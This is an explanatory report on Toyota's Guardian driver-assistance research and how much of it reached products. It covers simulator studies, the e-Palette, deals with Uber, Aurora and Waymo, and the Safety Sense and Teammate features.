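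The researchers then tested their assistant on simulated drivers, not on those 48 people. On a 960-meter section with sharp turns, it helped weak drivers who wanted to pass get 72 meters farther on average, and those who wanted to stay behind get 61 meters farther. An assistant that did not infer the driver's intent made both groups perform slightly worse. But help also slowed near-perfect drivers trying to pass on that section and led to more collisions. A system like Guardian therefore has to judge a driver's skill as well as intent, and should often leave a good driver alone.

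The evidence on dependence comes mainly from Shen and colleagues, who gave 48 people 25 practice runs each. One group practiced without help, one had full help throughout, and one had help that faded as they improved. Everyone then drove without help. On a 100-point scale, the fading group averaged 87, the unassisted group 68 and the full-help group 63. The full-help group had scored about 95 by the end of practice, so its scores with help were a poor measure of what its drivers had learned.

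Guardian might not have the same effect. At the full setting, the computer canceled the driver's force on the wheel, which made the person almost a passenger. Guardian is supposed to leave a normal driver alone more than 99 percent of the time, so the driver would still get plenty of practice. The more likely danger is that people would take more risks because they expected Guardian to rescue them. Pratt's slalom could teach drivers to expect this, since their mistakes at the wheel had no consequences. When Oh and colleagues removed the help, both assisted groups became slower while the unassisted group continued to improve. This suggests some dependence, but the differences were not statistically significant.

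### From racing simulators to ordinary roads

Racing is useful for these studies because it produces many dangerous moments in a short time, and nobody gets hurt in a simulator. In *AI Co-Drivers Shouldn't Drive You Off the Track*, d'Oleire Uquillas calls racing a stress test for this reason. The results should carry over best to the physical side of an emergency, such as how to brake and steer when the tires are near their limit and whether early, small corrections feel better than late, large ones.

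Oh and colleagues' results are less informative about how drivers react to an unexpected intervention. The participants knew that help might come, and those with the human-centered filter received it for almost a third of the session. A Guardian driver might go years without a serious intervention and then experience one while thinking about something else. The participants also sat in a stationary rig, so they never felt the car lurch.

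A racing circuit is also much simpler than a street. It has no pedestrians, intersections or oncoming traffic, and the simulator gives the computer the exact positions of the track and the other cars. The trials therefore barely test perception and prediction, which TRI named as the reason a car is harder to protect than a jet. Even in this simpler setting, the human-centered filter's clearest benefit was keeping cars on the track, and Oh and colleagues found no statistically significant reduction in collisions with the other car.

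## What reached Toyota's products and partnerships

One of Toyota's earliest plans for Guardian was to put it in a driverless vehicle. At CES in January 2018, Toyota (2018) presented the e-Palette, a box-shaped electric shuttle that businesses could fit out for ride-sharing, deliveries or retail. Its launch partners were Amazon, DiDi, Mazda, Pizza Hut and Uber. Toyota would give partners access to the vehicle's controls so they could install their own self-driving systems, with Guardian as a "safety net".

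Guardian was to be standard equipment on every e-Palette, regardless of which company's software drove it. Pratt called this "belt-and-suspenders" at CES the following year. If Guardian and the driving software each missed one hazard in 1,000, and their failures were unrelated, both would miss the same hazard only once in a million. In practice, some failures would coincide, because glare or heavy rain can impair both sets of sensors at once.

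TRI already used a simpler check on its own test cars. According to Toyota's 2020 white paper, a separate safety system, with its own code and hardware, limited how hard the main software could steer, brake and accelerate. This kept the car's behavior mild enough for a safety driver to take over, but a driverless shuttle would have no safety driver.

Removing the driver also weakened the case for Guardian. The white paper argued that Guardian could reach customers early because a human would handle the social side of driving, such as working out what other people at a busy intersection intend to do. In an e-Palette, the partner's software would have to do that, because Guardian might prevent a collision but could not replace a human driver's social judgment.

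### The Uber agreement

Toyota made a similar plan with Uber in August 2018, five months after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Toyota agreed to invest $500 million in Uber, and the companies planned to put both Uber's self-driving system and Guardian into Toyota Sienna minivans (Toyota, 2018). The two systems would monitor the road independently. Other companies would own and operate the minivans, and a pilot service on Uber's network would begin in 2021.

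In 2019, Toyota and its supplier Denso agreed to put another $667 million into Uber's self-driving unit. The SoftBank Vision Fund added $333 million, in a deal that valued the unit at $7.25 billion, according to Toyota Research Institute's *Toyota, DENSO and SoftBank Vision Fund to Invest $1 Billion*. Toyota also offered up to $300 million over three years toward development costs.

The planned service using Uber's technology in Siennas never started, according to The Robot Report. In December 2020, the self-driving company Aurora (2020) announced that it was buying Uber's self-driving unit. Carrier Management (2021) put the deal at $4 billion, 45 percent below the unit's earlier valuation.

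Toyota and Denso then signed a new agreement with Aurora. In September 2021, Aurora unveiled a Sienna prototype that used Aurora's driving system and built on Toyota's earlier work with Uber (Aurora, 2021). Some of the engineering therefore remained in use, but Toyota lost its chance to try Guardian as a backup on Uber's network.

Toyota began selling the e-Palette on September 15, 2025, at prices from 29 million yen (Toyota, 2025). It holds 17 people, including the driver, and has a top speed of 80 kilometers per hour. It can use a Level 2 system, and Toyota aims to launch Level 4 versions in fiscal year 2027. Buyers can still install other companies' driving systems, as Toyota promised in 2018. The sales announcement mentions redundant systems but not Guardian, so it provides no evidence that Toyota kept its promise to make Guardian standard.

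### "Guardian for all"

In his 2019 CES speech, Pratt announced that Toyota would offer Guardian to the rest of the industry. He wanted it on every car, "not just Toyotas", and called the idea "Guardian for all" (transcript published by Toyota Research Institute). Toyota might license the technology or supply whole systems, and the offer could also earn it large royalties and a better reputation for safety, according to Claims Journal's *Toyota Plans to Share Self-Driving Crash Avoidance Technology* (2019). Nineteen months after the speech, the white paper still said that Toyota "plans" to make the offer.

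The white paper gave Guardian priority in the near term because it could "save more lives sooner" than Chauffeur. TRI had already spent most of its effort on Guardian in 2018. But the white paper defined Guardian broadly, as a spectrum from lane departure alerts and automatic emergency braking at the "modest" end to a car that would never be responsible for a crash.

Whether Guardian has reached customers depends largely on which definition one uses. Toyota introduced its first radar-based pre-collision system in 2003, 12 years before it founded TRI, so by the broad definition a weak form of Guardian was on sale before anyone at TRI had worked on it. TRI's contribution was toward the upper end of the spectrum, where the car can swerve, accelerate and blend its commands with the driver's.

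### From research software to the RAV4

In December 2019, Pratt described on Toyota's website how TRI's research would reach production cars, which TRI was never supposed to build itself. TRI would build research cars to prove that an idea worked. Toyota Research Institute-Advanced Development (TRI-AD), the Tokyo company that was to run the public rides in P4, would turn the research into pre-production vehicles with dependable software. Toyota had set up TRI-AD with the suppliers Denso and Aisin in 2018. For mass production, Toyota and TRI-AD would work with J-QuAD Dynamics, a joint venture of Denso, Aisin Seiki, Advics and JTEKT.

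Pratt also said Toyota needed "breakthroughs" in what the systems could do for the price of their hardware before it could fit them to large numbers of vehicles. P4, with its eight lidars, was far from meeting that condition.

TRI-AD has since changed its name twice. TRI-AD (2020) announced that it would become Woven Planet Holdings in January 2021, with a subsidiary called Woven Core to develop automated driving. The company is now called Woven by Toyota.

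The latest RAV4, a popular SUV, has features developed on Arene, Woven by Toyota's software platform. The company's *Arene Debuts in Toyota's All-New RAV4* (2025) describes the car as the first Toyota with such features. Arene lets engineers reuse software in different car models, test it in simulated driving and, with customers' consent, collect data from their cars. Woven by Toyota also supplied AI models that detect surrounding objects and monitor the driver's condition.

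Guardian would need both kinds of model, and they came from a company Toyota had created to turn TRI's research into products. But the announcement does not say they originated with TRI or Guardian. Toyota says the organizations are connected, but it does not say that the RAV4 uses software from the test cars. Its launch announcement also credits better cameras and radar and does not mention lidar.

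### Human-centric intelligent driving

TRI continued its research on shared driving under another name, "human-centric intelligent driving". According to TRI's *Human-Centric Intelligent Driving*, self-driving cars were spreading more slowly than people had hoped, and some people would always prefer to drive themselves. TRI therefore wanted increasingly automated cars to collaborate with their drivers.

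MIT MechE's *Driving a human-machine collaboration* covered a talk by Avinash Balachandran, who directed TRI's Human Interactive Driving division. He showed one result, a system to help a driver whose car is drifting dangerously and about to leave the road. He said its purpose was "to amplify the human", nearly the same words Pratt had used for Guardian. The Robot Report wrote that the division was combining high levels of automation with high driver engagement, rather than working on robotaxis. This looks like Guardian's research program under a new name, though similar aims don't prove that TRI formally replaced one with the other.

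### What customers can buy

Toyota sells its crash-prevention features mainly as a package called Toyota Safety Sense. It published an overview of version 4.0 in February 2026 (Toyota, 2026) and described further functions when it launched the new RAV4 in Japan (Toyota, 2025). The table compares these features with what Guardian would do, according to Pratt and the white paper.

| Function | Guardian, 2019–2020 | Current Safety Sense |
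|---|---|---|
| Warn the driver | Sounds and images before it acts | Warnings of collisions ahead and lane departures |
| Brake | Yes, as one of several responses | Automatic emergency braking; the RAV4 also detects vehicles emerging from behind others at intersections |
| Correct the steering | Progressively, near the edge of the safety envelope | A slight steering force at lane departure; gentle steering on curves or near some objects |
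| Swerve into another lane | Yes, shown on a test track | Not listed |
| Accelerate out of danger | Yes, shown on a test track | Not listed as an emergency response |
| Prevent a slide | Yes, shown in a slalom | Not listed; stability control is a separate system |
| Deal with an incapacitated driver | Steered for a driver with closed eyes in a 2017 demonstration | The RAV4 in Japan can stop in its lane or, as an option, on the shoulder |
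| Check another company's self-driving system | Planned | Not listed |

Safety Sense is closest to Guardian in braking and differs most when braking is the wrong response. In TRI's reenactment of the Interstate 80 crash, Guardian escaped by speeding up. The RAV4 has a function that instead limits acceleration at low speed, and it now works while the car is turning.

The steering assistance is also much weaker than the corrections that Dallas and colleagues tested in TRI's research. Toyota's overview describes the force that counters a lane departure as "slight" and warns that this feature "is not a collision-avoidance system".

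Neither the overview nor the RAV4 announcement mentions Guardian or blended envelope control. An undated page on Toyota's Irish website still reads "We are designing Guardian". There is good evidence that customers can buy the more modest systems on Toyota's spectrum, but these documents contain no evidence that they can buy the blended control Pratt presented in 2019.

Toyota also sells a package called Teammate, which does more of the driving. Its Advanced Drive feature was available on the 2022 Mirai, a hydrogen-powered sedan. According to Toyota's *Advanced Drive FAQs*, it can steer, brake, accelerate, change lanes and overtake on highways while the driver supervises. In some conditions, drivers can take their hands off the wheel while a camera system checks whether their eyes are on the road. On some Camrys, Toyota offers the more limited Traffic Jam Assist, which works hands-free below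 25 miles per hour on limited-access roads and requires a trial or paid subscription.

Advanced Drive is a Level 2 system, and Pratt had criticized such systems in 2017 for the demands they place on human attention. Monitoring the driver's eyes can detect someone looking at a phone, but a camera cannot easily tell whether a driver who faces the road is paying attention.

Teammate is the product line that Toyota ties most clearly to its two-track research. Pratt wrote in 2019 that Toyota was using Chauffeur's underlying technologies to develop both Teammate and Guardian. Sharing technology does not make Advanced Drive a version of Guardian or Chauffeur. Guardian was supposed to leave a competent driver alone, whereas Advanced Drive takes over the routine work and leaves the driver to watch for mistakes.

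### Robotaxis with Waymo's software

Toyota is now pursuing driverless taxis with Waymo. The companies announced a preliminary agreement in April 2025 and a more definite plan on October 30, 2026. Toyota will build a robotaxi version of its bZ4X electric SUV at the Takaoka plant in Toyota City, Japan, where workers will also install Waymo's hardware (Toyota, 2026). The companies will begin testing and validating a fleet in Japan in 2027, and plan to use the cars in the United Kingdom and other Waymo markets in the following years.

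The announcement doesn't give the number of cars or a date when passengers in Japan will be able to ride in them. Its commitments on privately owned cars are much weaker. Toyota and Waymo will "continue to explore" self-driving technology for these cars, but the announcement names no model or date and doesn't promise to sell anything. Together with Woven by Toyota, they will also explore whether lessons from Waymo's taxis could make roads safer for other people.

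The bZ4X taxis would provide much of what Chauffeur was meant to offer people who cannot drive, but with another company's software. The cars will have automatic doors and extra legroom to make them easier to use. People who cannot drive and live outside the taxis' service areas would still need a privately owned self-driving car, which Toyota is only exploring.

Guardian does not appear in Toyota's plan with Waymo either. The announcement describes Toyota's contribution as manufacturing and vehicle development, and mentions no second system to check Waymo's driving. In 2018, by contrast, Toyota wanted to fit its own safety system to vehicles that used Uber's software.

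### The bet on Guardian first

TRI's 2017 prediction that Guardian would reach customers before Chauffeur was right if Guardian includes automatic emergency braking. By 2020, Toyota had made Safety Sense or its Lexus equivalent standard on nearly every model and trim level it sold in the United States. The prediction looks wrong if Guardian means blended envelope control, because Waymo already carries passengers in self-driving cars.

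In Toyota's announcement, Waymo co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said that, where the company operates, it is "up to 20x safer than human drivers" for serious crash injuries. Twenty times safer would mean 95 percent fewer such injuries for the same amount of driving, but "up to" makes this the top of a range. The announcement does not give the mileage, the number of injuries or which human drivers Waymo was compared with.

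Those details matter because serious injuries are rare, so a small fleet's rate can depend on a handful of crashes, much as AutoX's 2020 ranking depended on two disengagements. A fair comparison also has to use human drivers on the same streets. National averages include country roads at night, drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety equipment, so they could make a new taxi in a well-mapped city look safer than it is.

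Evaluating emergency braking and stability control requires a different comparison, between similar cars with and without the feature, on all the roads where their owners drive. Toyota's overview of Safety Sense and its RAV4 announcement give no measured reduction in crashes. These features plausibly reduce crashes, but the mixed record of anti-lock brakes is a reason not to assume how large the reduction is.

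Even a small safety benefit could prevent many crashes if enough cars had it. Suppose a driver-assistance package prevented 1 percent of serious crashes over the trillion miles that Pratt estimated Toyota's vehicles cover each year. Robotaxis that prevented 95 percent would have to replace about 10.5 billion miles of human driving to match that, assuming the same initial crash rate. At 50,000 miles a year each, that would take about 210,000 taxis.

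The 1 percent figure is only an illustration, but the calculation shows why Toyota could reasonably put inexpensive assistance in every car before perfecting a driverless one. The calculation supports emergency braking more strongly than the rest of Guardian. Guardian's more ambitious functions might prevent crashes that braking cannot, but they have no track record in customers' cars, and expensive sensors would limit how many cars could have them.

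Pratt's caution about self-driving cars has held up fairly well. TRI forecast that several manufacturers would have Level 4 cars in specific places by January 2027, which could still happen. Waymo already runs a Level 4 service in limited areas, but it supplies the driving system and relies on carmakers for vehicles, so it only partly fits the forecast. Toyota is still preparing its Level 4 e-Palette and will not start testing the Waymo taxis in Japan until 2027.

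Critics say Toyota has been too slow, though they are often talking about its software as a whole rather than Guardian. In 2019, Guidehouse Insights said Toyota was developing technology platforms "instead of urgently pushing for commercialization". InsideEVs later wrote that the 2026 RAV4 was getting simple software features "that its rivals have had for years". Motor1's *'Zero Fatalities, Zero Accidents:' Toyota Wants Software To Make Cars Safer* blamed the delay on Toyota's caution. It also objected that moving controls such as fan speed to the touchscreen could make driving less safe.

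Yoshinori Futonagane, the RAV4's chief engineer, told Motor1 that voice control would distract drivers less than buttons or menus. He said engineers had used data from older versions of Safety Sense to improve the new one. The eventual goal was no deaths and no accidents, but he said the RAV4 was "almost just at the starting line".

When he announced the Waymo agreement, Toyota executive vice president Hiroki Nakajima said that safety technology "makes the biggest difference when it reaches as many people as possible". That is a good defense of making emergency braking standard, but it will apply to Guardian's more ambitious functions only if Toyota can make them cheap and reliable enough for a car like the RAV4.
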